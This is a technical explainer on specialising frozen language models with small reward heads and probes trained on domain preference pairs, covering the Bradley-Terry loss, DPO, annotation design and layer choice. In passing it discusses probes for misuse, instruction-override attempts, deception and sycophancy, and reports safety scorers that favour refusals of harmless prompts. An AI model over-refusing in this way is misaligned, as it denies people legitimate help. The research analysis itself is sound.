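# Adapting a Frozen Language Model with a Small Reward Head Trained on Domain-Specific Preferences

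## What a reward head on a frozen model is

A large language model writes text by predicting what should come next, one fragment at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on enormous amounts of text. The resulting model is general-purpose, so someone who wants it to meet the standards of one narrow field (for example, answering computer-security questions without helping intruders, or wording medical notes the way one hospital wants them) usually trains it further, which changes the weights.

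A reward head is a small function that developers use to specialise a frozen language model, which is one whose weights stay the same throughout. The frozen model is called the backbone. The head takes in some of the numbers the backbone computes while processing a text and outputs a single score for how good that text is by the standards of the field. Developers train the head on examples of better and worse responses, perhaps a thousand of them.

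### From text to hidden states

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), an English token averages a little under four characters. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and outputs a new vector for each token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

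Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, has hidden states of the same size but 36 layers, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). For a 500-token response, the Llama model therefore produces 16,000 hidden states, or about 65 million numbers. A reward head usually needs very few of them. Since each hidden state draws on all the tokens before it, the one at the last token can reflect the whole prompt and response, and many heads use only that one.

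A small head is possible because weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers often mean something, even if no single number does. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3,000 instances from a set of mathematics problems. They averaged the hidden states over each of the model's solutions and fitted a linear classifier (a weighted sum with a cut-off) to separate right solutions from wrong ones. At every layer, the classifier was correct about 80% of the time on held-out problems. The model solves roughly 47% of such problems at the first attempt, so guessing would have been correct little more than half the time.

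### From a hidden state to a score

The simplest reward head is one line of arithmetic:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a vector of the same length that the developers train, and $b$ is one more trained number. The dot stands for multiplying each number in $h$ by the matching number in $w$ and adding the results. If hidden states had only three numbers, with $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (0.5, 1, 2)$ and $b = 0.1$, the score would be $1 - 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.1$. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far $h$ lies along it.

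*CRISP* (2026), which scores answers for cultural propriety, applies this formula to the hidden state of the last token. *OR Else* (2026) uses a slightly bigger head, a small neural network with one intermediate layer of 512 units between the hidden state and the score, so the score doesn't have to be a plain weighted sum. A reward head is called a "head" because of its position. In *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), it sits on top of the model's layers, in place of the component that predicts the next token.

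### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The head needs labelled examples to learn which direction counts as good. Developers mostly collect these as preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, rather than asking experts to score every response out of ten. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings, and that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores in synthetic tests. In computer security, the prompt might ask how to check a company's mail server for weak passwords. The better response explains how to audit a server one administers, and the worse one supplies a script for guessing passwords on anyone's server.

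To get from such labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it for language models in this form, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt:

$$P(\text{response 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

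The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap, usually written $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. If response 1 scores 3.2 and response 2 scores 2.2, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers response 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 88% when the gap is 2, and 95% when the gap is 3.

Training fits $w$ to the preference pairs. For each pair, the developers compute a loss, $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $r^+$ is the score of the preferred response and $r^-$ is the score of the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the head scores the two equally, 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. An optimiser then repeatedly adjusts $w$ in small steps to lower the average loss.

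The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, $r^+ - r^-$. The constant $b$ cancels in this difference, so preference pairs give no information about it, and *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) leaves it out. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a developer who wants to block every response below some fixed score has to calibrate that cut-off with other data.

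A probe is similar to a reward head but avoids this problem. Both are small functions of hidden states, but a probe's labels are usually yes-or-no judgements of single texts ("is this a request for help with a cyberattack?"), and its training determines the constant $b$. Much of the evidence from safety work comes from probes. The arithmetic applies directly to reward heads, but the accuracy figures apply less directly, because telling an attack from an innocent request is a different task from ranking two acceptable-looking answers.

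### How much is trained

A linear head on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 trained numbers, counting $b$, while the backbone has about 8 billion. At two bytes per number, the head takes up 8 kilobytes and the model 16 gigabytes. More elaborate heads are still much smaller than full models. The scorer of Guo and colleagues uses hidden states from all layers and has about 270,000 trained numbers on Llama-3.1-8B. Guo and colleagues compare it with six ordinary reward models, which have between 6.7 and 13 billion. The head in *OR Else* has about a million, on a backbone of a billion.

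*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the usual argument for why so few parameters might be enough. The backbone has already learned general representations from a vast amount of text, so the preference data only has to determine how to weigh them, and earlier work found that retraining just the last layer of a neural network on a small dataset can make the network more robust. But the head can only use what the frozen representations make available. This may have limited the head in *OR Else*, which ordered only 60–61% of its 8,000 training pairs correctly. Noisy labels may be part of the reason, since *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on some older preference datasets reaches at most 60–70% because the annotators disagree. But the backbone was also small and compressed to four bits per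 weight.

Three alternative methods come up throughout this report. The first is full fine-tuning, which continues training a model on new data and updates every weight. It gives training the most freedom to change the model, but it produces a complete new copy of the model for each task.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each original weight matrix fixed and added to it the product of two thin matrices, training only those. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and thin matrices of width 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000. The added matrices still change the model's hidden states and output, and developers can merge them permanently into the original weights.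 A reward head leaves the model's hidden states and output unchanged.

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It uses the same preference pairs but trains the generator, the model that writes the responses, with no separate reward model in between. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

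where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed copy from before training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the generator to that copy. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The place of the score goes to a measure of how much more likely the response has become since training began, so lowering the loss makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. DPO specifies what to optimise, and a developer can run it with full fine-tuning or with LoRA.

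### Where the idea came from

Researchers first fitted small linear functions to a network's internal activations as a way to study the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on each layer of several image-recognition networks without letting the probes affect the networks. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the deepest block, even though nobody had trained the intermediate layers to suit a linear classifier.

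Scoring text by learned preferences comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first version of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, built an early reward model by adding a randomly initialised linear function to the final output of a copy of GPT-2 and training the two together. They tried several times to use a single network for both scoring and writing, which would have saved computation. But they had at most 60,000 human-labelled samples for the scoring and 2 million training episodes for the writing, and could not train the network for both tasks without overfitting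 the scorer. Freezing the backbone avoids this problem because training the head cannot change how the model writes.

For some years, though, the trained copy was the standard design. Several proposals to keep the backbone frozen appeared in 2024. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, fitted a small network to the last-layer output of Google's Gemini Nano, blocked the training signal from reaching Nano's own weights, and used the scores to pick the best of many sampled responses. Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Probe*, did much the same with a single linear function. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, tried their "direct preference heads" on frozen models and on one they trained jointly with the head. The design has since reached products, at least as probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building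 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their work informed the probes now used to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

### What a score cannot do

A reward head only outputs a score, so users see the same text they would have seen without it unless other software acts on that score. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović call this the main limitation of their heads, which can detect harmful output but cannot make the model less likely to produce it. A system can use the scores to pick the best of several responses, stop a response whose score crosses a threshold, or steer the text as the model generates it. None of these methods changes the generator's weights, so the model keeps its abilities in other fields, along with any bad behaviour the scores miss, and running it without the head restores its original behaviour.

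Whoever builds such a system must decide whether to train the scorer's backbone and whether to train the generator. These decisions are independent, though people often confuse them because both involve fine-tuning a language model. *OR Else* is the clearest example of their independence, since it freezes the scorer's backbone but uses the scores to train a generator. The scorer's backbone can also be partly trained. *CRISP* trains the whole backbone along with its linear head, whereas *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts the backbone with LoRA and trains only the scoring layer in full.

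| | Generator frozen | Generator trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorer's backbone frozen** | Dwaracherla and colleagues: a small network on Gemini Nano picks among Nano's responses | *OR Else*: a head on a frozen Llama model supplies the rewards for training |
| **Scorer's backbone trained** | The reward models that Guo and colleagues use for comparison, which pick among a fixed model's answers | Ziegler and colleagues: classic RLHF |

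The decisions interact when one model serves as both backbone and generator. This arrangement takes the least compute because the model has already computed the hidden states while writing the response. As Kramár and colleagues point out for probes, the only extra computation is running the small function itself. A separate backbone has to process every response again. But if the developers later fine-tune the shared model, its hidden states shift, and a head fitted to the old ones may no longer score correctly. They then have to retrain the head or score with a frozen copy of the old model, which takes the extra compute of a separate backbone.

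## Collecting preferences from a narrow domain

A reward head learns a field's standards entirely from the preference pairs. In a set of only a thousand pairs, vague annotator instructions or a recurring pattern in the model-written responses can affect most of the labels. The training loss cannot distinguish these effects from the standards the developers wanted.

### Writing the criterion

The criterion is the question an annotator answers about each pair of responses. "Which response is better?" is a poor criterion for safety work because it mixes qualities that often conflict, which forces each annotator to trade them off privately. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking how to make a bomb. A response with the right materials, proportions and suppliers is accurate, informative and obedient, and each of these qualities makes it more dangerous.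 Its annotators therefore judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmless. In one of the published pairs, both responses explain how to break into a government database, and the annotators chose one as more helpful and the other as more harmless.

Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned three generators, once with separate labels and once with a single combined label. With separate labels, the tuned versions of two generators beat the originals on harmlessness in 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons, against 88.6% and 86.8% with the combined label. The third generator's results were nearly the same with either kind of label. Part of the gain may come from the training algorithm, which changed along with the labels.

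In medicine, fluency is usually the quality to rate separately. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians and psychologists which response was more accurate under current guidelines and, in a separate question, which was clearer. *ProMedical* (2026) scores medical answers for basic proficiency and for extra merit, and adds a safety veto.

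Even a criterion that is rated separately can be too loosely defined. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to mental-health prompts from 1 to 5 on eight factors. They agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". One psychiatrist gave 332 responses a 2 on this factor, and explained afterwards that high scores went only to responses that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

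Jafari and colleagues read this as a conflict of values that better measurement cannot remove. They are probably right that no wording would have changed either psychiatrist's mind, but a developer doesn't need to change their minds. Both could give the same answer to "Which response tells the user that it comes from an AI?" Someone still has to decide whether the product should follow that standard, and it is better to do so before labelling. Otherwise the standard depends on who happened to label which pair.

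Developers can also look for weak criteria in a pilot. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, divided safety into ten rules, such as avoiding stereotypes about race, gender or sexual orientation. A language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, scored both responses in about 70,000 human-labelled pairs on every rule. For each rule they computed the entropy of its scores,

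$$H = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the share of responses that received score $z$. A rule that spreads responses evenly over five scores has an entropy of 1.61. One that puts 90% of them on a single score and divides the rest evenly has 0.46. The more evenly a rule's scores were spread, the less often the rule picked the response that humans had preferred. The correlation across the ten rules was −0.93, and −0.96 on the pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF alone.

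The ENCORE method weights each rule in proportion to $e^{-H/2}$, so the second rule in this example would count about 1.8 times as much as the first. On RewardBench, the public test set by Lambert and colleagues, ENCORE ranked 88.5% of the safety pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% when the rules had equal weights.

A good rule can also have high entropy. If a rule gave each of five scores to a fifth of the responses, always in the right order, it would have the highest possible entropy and perfect accuracy. A rule with zero entropy is useless because it gives every response the same score, a case that Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge but think unlikely in practice. Evenly spread ratings are a good reason to reread a rule and check it against some human labels, but not to discard it automatically.

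### Choosing who judges

HealthRubrics is the largest recent set of expert-labelled medical pairs with a well-documented procedure. To build it, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started in *ClinAlign* with 103,575 real user queries, each with responses from different chatbots and a label from an ordinary user. They used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical queries. Three physicians then independently relabelled every pair, and the majority vote determined the final label.

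All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. They matched the original users less often than they matched each other. The table compares these figures with others, including those from *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), in which eight physicians labeled clinical choices as promoting, violating or leaving aside a particular value.

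| Task | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better medical answer (Lyu and colleagues) | Two physicians | about 70% |
| The same task | A physician and an ordinary user | 60–64% |
| Pick the better advice (Szymanski and colleagues) | Dietitians and a language model | 68% |
| The same task | Psychologists and a language model | 64% |
| Tag the values in a clinical choice (*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*) | Two physicians | 59% |
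| Label safety data (Ji and colleagues) | A crowd worker and a researcher | 84% |
| The same task | A crowd worker and GPT-4 | 82% |

Guessing between two responses would produce 50% agreement, so the physicians' 70% leaves much room for individual judgement. The figures for safety data look much better, but the crowd workers saw GPT-4's recommended label and analysis before choosing their own, which probably raised their agreement with GPT-4 and with anyone else who had seen its advice. Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for hazards that any careful reader can recognise. But Ji and colleagues told theirs to set aside questions that needed specialist knowledge of coding, finance or physics, and most questions in a narrow domain may need specialist knowledge.

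Hiring experts to label a set this small can be inexpensive. HealthRubrics took 632 hours of physicians' time at $24 an hour. The total was $15,173, or about $2.16 a pair, which seems to cover checking written scoring criteria as well as choosing the better response. At that rate, a thousand pairs would cost a little over $2,000, though physicians in many countries charge several times as much.

More experts don't always mean a clearer signal. Before rating anything, the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues spent 90 minutes together practising with the scales. Even so, only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. This share is called the intraclass correlation. If it is $\rho$ for one rater, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

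$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

which gives 0.53 for three raters with $\rho = 0.27$. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), single experts rating counselling transcripts mostly had reliabilities of 0.20–0.26, and the averaged scores reached 0.79–0.84 with eight to ten experts per transcript. Those averages are only descriptive, because different experts saw different transcripts.

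Preference pairs remove one source of this disagreement. The most lenient psychiatrist's mean rating was 4.19 and the strictest's was 3.64, but a constant gap like this cancels when the same person compares two responses. The raters still differ in what they value. One put avoiding harm first, another cared whether the user would keep seeking help, and the third wanted responses to fit the user's culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such views produces a standard no clinician holds, and they found more disagreement on responses about suicide than on those about attention disorders. A developer can choose one school of practice and recruit annotators who follow it, or train a separate head for each school, which adds little storage when a head takes up a few kilobytes.

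Language models are the cheapest judges, and they have improved since Szymanski and colleagues tested them in 2024. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two models rated emotional-support responses for three qualities, "soothe", "reframe" and "endorse". Their agreement with the average of two experts' ratings had a kappa of 0.63–0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 60 responses, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.80 for "soothe" but only 0.40 for "endorse". An average of two ratings is easier to match than either one, so these numbers don't show that the models beat the experts.

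The models may also make more uniform mistakes than people do. In the counselling study, the models often rewarded a respectful tone, tidy structure and quick planning in transcripts with little emotional depth. A head trained on such labels would learn to reward the same things. It seems safest to use models to sort prompts and find candidate pairs, and to have experts supply the labels.

Whoever the annotators are, they should all judge some of the same pairs. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) uses a design that scales down well. Nine physicians all rated the same 200 items to measure their agreement. They divided another 3,600 items so that each physician rated 800 and each item received two ratings. A tenth physician rated the items on which the first two had reached no majority. The choice of training loss determines how the remaining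 disagreements are treated.

### Making the pairs

The best source of training responses is the generator that will be deployed, because the head will score only that generator's responses. HealthRubrics instead uses responses from many chatbots. A head trained on them might learn to distinguish strong chatbots from weak ones, which would help little in ranking several responses from one model.

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, trained a scorer on a generator's hidden states using PKU-SafeRLHF. They then sampled new responses from the generator and used the scorer to arrange them into preference pairs. On average, 25.7% of the generator's outputs were unsafe after DPO on the original pairs, compared with 22.8% after DPO on the new pairs. This is only indirect evidence for sampling from the deployed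 model, because the labels changed along with the responses and the experiment trained the generator instead of keeping it frozen.

Experts can also label the generator's responses while talking to it. Ten mental-health professionals chatted with *Eeyore* (2025), a model that plays a depressed client, and compared two replies at each turn. Of their 317 judgements, 82% were clear preferences and 16% were "equally good", and the developers kept 250 of the judgements.

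Random sampling produces many pairs in which one response is obviously worse, and developers often make the difference even easier to spot. Ji and colleagues generated ten candidates for the second response, kept the three least similar to the first, discarded garbled text and picked one at random. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) builds its pairs from GPT-4o's ratings of four counselling replies to each client. The replies in each of its 34,329 training pairs differ by at least one point on a five-point scale, and its test pairs match the highest-rated reply with the lowest. Clear gaps make the labels more reliable, but they leave out the close comparisons a reward head must make when choosing among several decent responses. A dataset for a narrow domain needs some pairs in which both responses look acceptable but an expert can explain why one is better.

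Problems can also arise when the preferred and rejected responses come from different sources. *DecoupledESC* (2025) pairs reference replies from an existing dataset of emotional-support conversations with model-written replies that have named faults, such as a lack of empathy. Even if every label is right, a head could learn to recognise the writer. It could also learn to favour longer responses. Ji and colleagues' rules for helpfulness prefer a refusal with an explanation to a bare "Sorry, I can't help you", which is sensible but makes the longer refusal win. Developers can check how well length alone predicts the labels, then add pairs in which the shorter response wins until length no longer predicts them.

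Refusals are the clearest case. Li, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer on their 70,000 safety pairs. On one group of RewardBench prompts that a model should refuse, it ranked the refusal first 99.3% of the time. On harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, it ranked the helpful answer first just 13.6% of the time, far below chance. Starting from a reward model already trained on broader preferences raised this to 60.0%. They trained the whole backbone, but a head on a frozen backbone could learn the same shortcut of favoring refusals.

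The refusals should vary in form as well as in how they word an apology. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also counts a response as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information, or if it dwells on risks without addressing the request. A good preference set contains all of these forms, and in some pairs the refusal should be the rejected response.

### A correct label and a wrong lesson

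In one pair from PKU-SafeRLHF, the user's company faces a government lawsuit, and the user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Response A explains how to disguise the payment. Response B warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. The annotators preferred B on both criteria, and few people would disagree. But B is also about 40 words shorter, and the label is consistent with a preference for warnings, mentions of lawyers or shorter responses.

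Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 when a response helps with a crime and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when it declines and 0 otherwise. Then A is $(1, 0)$, B is $(0, 1)$, and the difference $d$, preferred minus rejected, is $(-1, 1)$. If the head's weights start at zero, one training step of size 1 on the Bradley-Terry loss moves them to $d/2$, or $w = (-0.5, 0.5)$. The head now adds 0.5 to the reward when a response declines and subtracts 0.5 when it helps with a crime.

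Next, a compliance officer asks what counts as a bribe, for a staff training course. A clear answer is $(0, 0)$ and scores 0, while a refusal is $(0, 1)$ and scores 0.5, so the head predicts a 62% chance that people prefer the refusal. More pairs like the first would only strengthen this mistake. To correct it, we can add the officer's question as a pair in which the answer wins, with the difference $(0, -1)$. Weights of $(-2, -1)$ then order both pairs correctly, with a margin of 1 each. Helping with the bribe scores −2, refusing scores −1 and answering the harmless question scores 0, which is the intended ranking.

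Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and nobody can list every shortcut in advance. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests relied mainly on the way instructions were phrased and on trigger words. Pairs are therefore especially useful when both responses share vocabulary and format but differ in the quality that matters. The earlier mail-server example would be such a pair if both responses discussed passwords and scripts.

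Correct labels can also be misread when "selected" marks the worse response. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026), which trains on both PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's older HH-RLHF, explains that the crowd workers who built the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF selected the more harmful response. Ji and colleagues use the same convention for the harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF when they train a model to predict harm. A developer who takes "selected" to mean "preferred" would train the reward head to score harmful responses higher.

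### Covering rare cases

If developers draw a thousand prompts in proportion to real traffic, a hazard that makes up 1% of that traffic gets about ten preference pairs. Common hazards then dominate the average loss, so the head can do badly on the rare one while barely raising it. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* that safety datasets generally have this imbalance. They take the claim from earlier work and do not measure it, though Ji and colleagues also say that some of their own 19 harm categories need more data.

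Cheng and colleagues' method, DR-IRL, starts with 1,000 harmful instructions in each of seven categories, including privacy, mental health and physical harm. A language model writes a refusal to each, and a reward model for each category learns to score these refusals above the trained model's own responses. Compared with a single reward model, using seven raised a score for resisting attempts to bypass safeguards from 0.918 to 0.936, raised refusals of toxic real-world prompts from 71.5% to 74.2%, and increased computing time by a fifth.

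That comparison shows a modest gain from separate scorers, but it does not isolate the effect of balancing the data, because no run changed only the balance. Every example in the balanced set ends in a refusal, so a reward head trained on it could learn the shortcut in the bribery example. Balancing the categories still makes sense for a small set, provided each category also includes harmless questions that should be answered.

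### Splitting by prompt or topic

Developers hold back some pairs to test the head on data it was not trained on. Choosing a random tenth of the pairs fails when several pairs share a prompt. PKU-SafeRLHF has 166,800 pairs for 44,600 prompts, or nearly four per prompt. If each prompt has exactly four, the chance that the training data includes at least one other pair with the same prompt as a given held-out pair is $1 - 0.1^3$, or 99.9%. The two pairs may even share a response. The head can then do well by recognising the prompt, and its test accuracy will be too high.

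Even a small head can memorise its training pairs. A linear head on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can normally order any 1,000 pairs perfectly, even with random labels, because it has more weights than pairs to fit. All pairs from one prompt must therefore go on the same side of the split between training and held-out data.

Lyu and colleagues split their data by question, using 3,000 health questions for training and 2,000 for testing. They fine-tuned a small generator on three model-written answers to each training question. Its score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the test questions fluctuated with no lasting gain. If they had instead pooled the 9,000 answers and held some out at random, nearly every test question would also have been a training question, and they could have missed the generator's failure to improve on new questions.

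Two prompts can be worded differently but make the same request. Ji and colleagues lengthened some of their prompts by having a model invent a background story for the request, so a dataset may contain both the original and the longer version. *ProMedical* removes questions with nearly the same meaning and checks the training data against the test sets. A developer can similarly group similar prompts and assign each group to a single split.

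Holding out whole topics is a stricter test than holding out individual questions. If the training pairs cover phishing, testing on new phishing questions estimates how well the head will do on more of the same. Leaving phishing out of training altogether estimates how well it will do on a threat nobody thought to include, and that score will usually be lower. A developer who expects new kinds of request needs both estimates, and should fix the split before using any results to choose a layer or tune the head. The rarer the errors the test has to detect, the more pairs the developer needs to hold out.

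## Choosing which internal activations the head reads

A simple reward head takes a single vector as input, so developers have to choose a layer and one or more tokens to read. If they choose several tokens, they also need a rule for combining (pooling) the hidden states. Because the backbone is frozen, they can run each training text through it once, save the hidden states and compare many options with little extra compute. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) needed 222 seconds to choose among the layers of Llama 3.2 3B and then a third of a second to train the probe.

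The usual starting point is the last token's hidden state at a layer near the middle. Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response. The argument for a middle layer is weaker. Hidden states in the first layers still depend mostly on their own token, while those in the last layers have to support next-token prediction, which may leave less room to represent the text's overall quality. Experiments support avoiding the first layers much more clearly than avoiding the last ones.

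### How much the layer matters

Ermellino and colleagues searched each layer of eight small models for the direction that best separated 250 safe prompts from 250 unsafe ones. They compared the layers on another 100 prompts and trained a linear probe at the best one. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing would get 0.5. The table shows test results for probes at six depths of Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer.

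| Test prompts | Layer 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education policy | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Social media policy | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Attempts to override instructions | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Implicit hate speech | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The scores climb steeply over the early layers, peak about halfway through the model and then hardly fall. In every test, the layer the method chose scored within 0.015 of the best one. Many layers are nearly as good as the best, so choosing one this close is fairly easy. With 100 validation prompts, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is as large as most of the differences among layers 8 to 28.

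Ermellino and colleagues also argue that their direction plays a causal role in how the model represents safety. They subtract a multiple of the probe's unit-length direction $\hat w$ from an unsafe prompt's hidden state $h$ and feed the result back into the same probe. But the new score is

$$w \cdot (h - \alpha \hat w) + b = (w \cdot h + b) - \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

so a large enough $\alpha$ must flip the verdict, whatever the backbone does with that direction. A random direction, their control, is nearly perpendicular to $w$ and barely changes the score. To test the causal claim, they would have to put the edited hidden state back into the backbone and see whether its responses change.

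The best layer also varies with the quality the head has to detect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks. They chose layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. They suggest that more complex judgements form in later layers, since detecting sycophancy, for example, requires comparing a reply with the truth of the user's claim. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and layer 12 had little advantage on deception, where every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996.

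Other results favour even later layers. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for 14 categories of harm at several depths. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy almost always rose with depth (rank correlation 0.93 over eight layers). The correlation was 0.66 for Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct and −0.21 for the same model without instruction tuning. Uehara and colleagues infer that instruction tuning moves safety information into later layers. But the confidence intervals for the two 9B models overlap (−0.05 to 0.93 and −0.79 to 0.56), so the data are also compatible with no difference between them. Accuracy varied by only about 3 percentage points between layers of the same model, compared with about 8 between models.

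A developer with a thousand preference pairs can reasonably try four or five layers in the upper two-thirds of the model and choose one whose neighbours do about equally well, since an isolated peak is more likely to be luck. Most of this evidence comes from probes that classify single texts, so the comparison should use the developer's own preference pairs. It should also be repeated for steering, because the best layers for reading a quality may not be the best for changing it. For sycophancy and high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio found the strongest steering effects in layers 6 to 10, about ten layers before the best ones for detection.

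### Which tokens to read

The simplest alternative to the last token is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all $T$ tokens. For a linear head, this is the same as scoring every token and averaging the scores:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot h_t$$

Attention pooling takes a weighted average instead. It learns a second vector $q$ and gives token $t$ a weight proportional to $e^{q \cdot h_t}$, with the weights summing to 1, so training determines how much each token counts.

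Bajwa and Poesio found that the best rule depends on where the evidence appears in the text. Their sycophancy data are short templated replies, such as a model saying that Bishkek is in Germany or in Kyrgyzstan. The replies differ mainly in the final word, so averaging over a dozen tokens dilutes the difference. On a new topic, arithmetic, the best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.88, and the two mean-pooled probes scored lowest. For high-stakes situations, the evidence is spread over a whole conversation. On real conversations, mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.77 and attention pooling 0.76, while the last-token probes reached only 0.69.

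These differences are smaller than the effect of distribution shift. On the high-stakes task, every probe's score was 0.20 to 0.28 lower on real conversations than on synthetic single messages. No pooling rule can make up for training data that differ greatly from the data the probe is used on.

Mean pooling can miss a short harmful passage in a long, otherwise acceptable response. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which reads prompts and responses at layer 48 of a frozen Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, includes a rule for this case that scores each token, averages the scores within every 16-token window and keeps the highest average. Suppose that 16 neighbouring tokens in a 500-token response each score 5 for harm and the rest score 0. The response scores 0.16 under mean pooling and 5 under the windowed rule. This difference grows with response length, so the choice of pooling method matters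 most for very long inputs.

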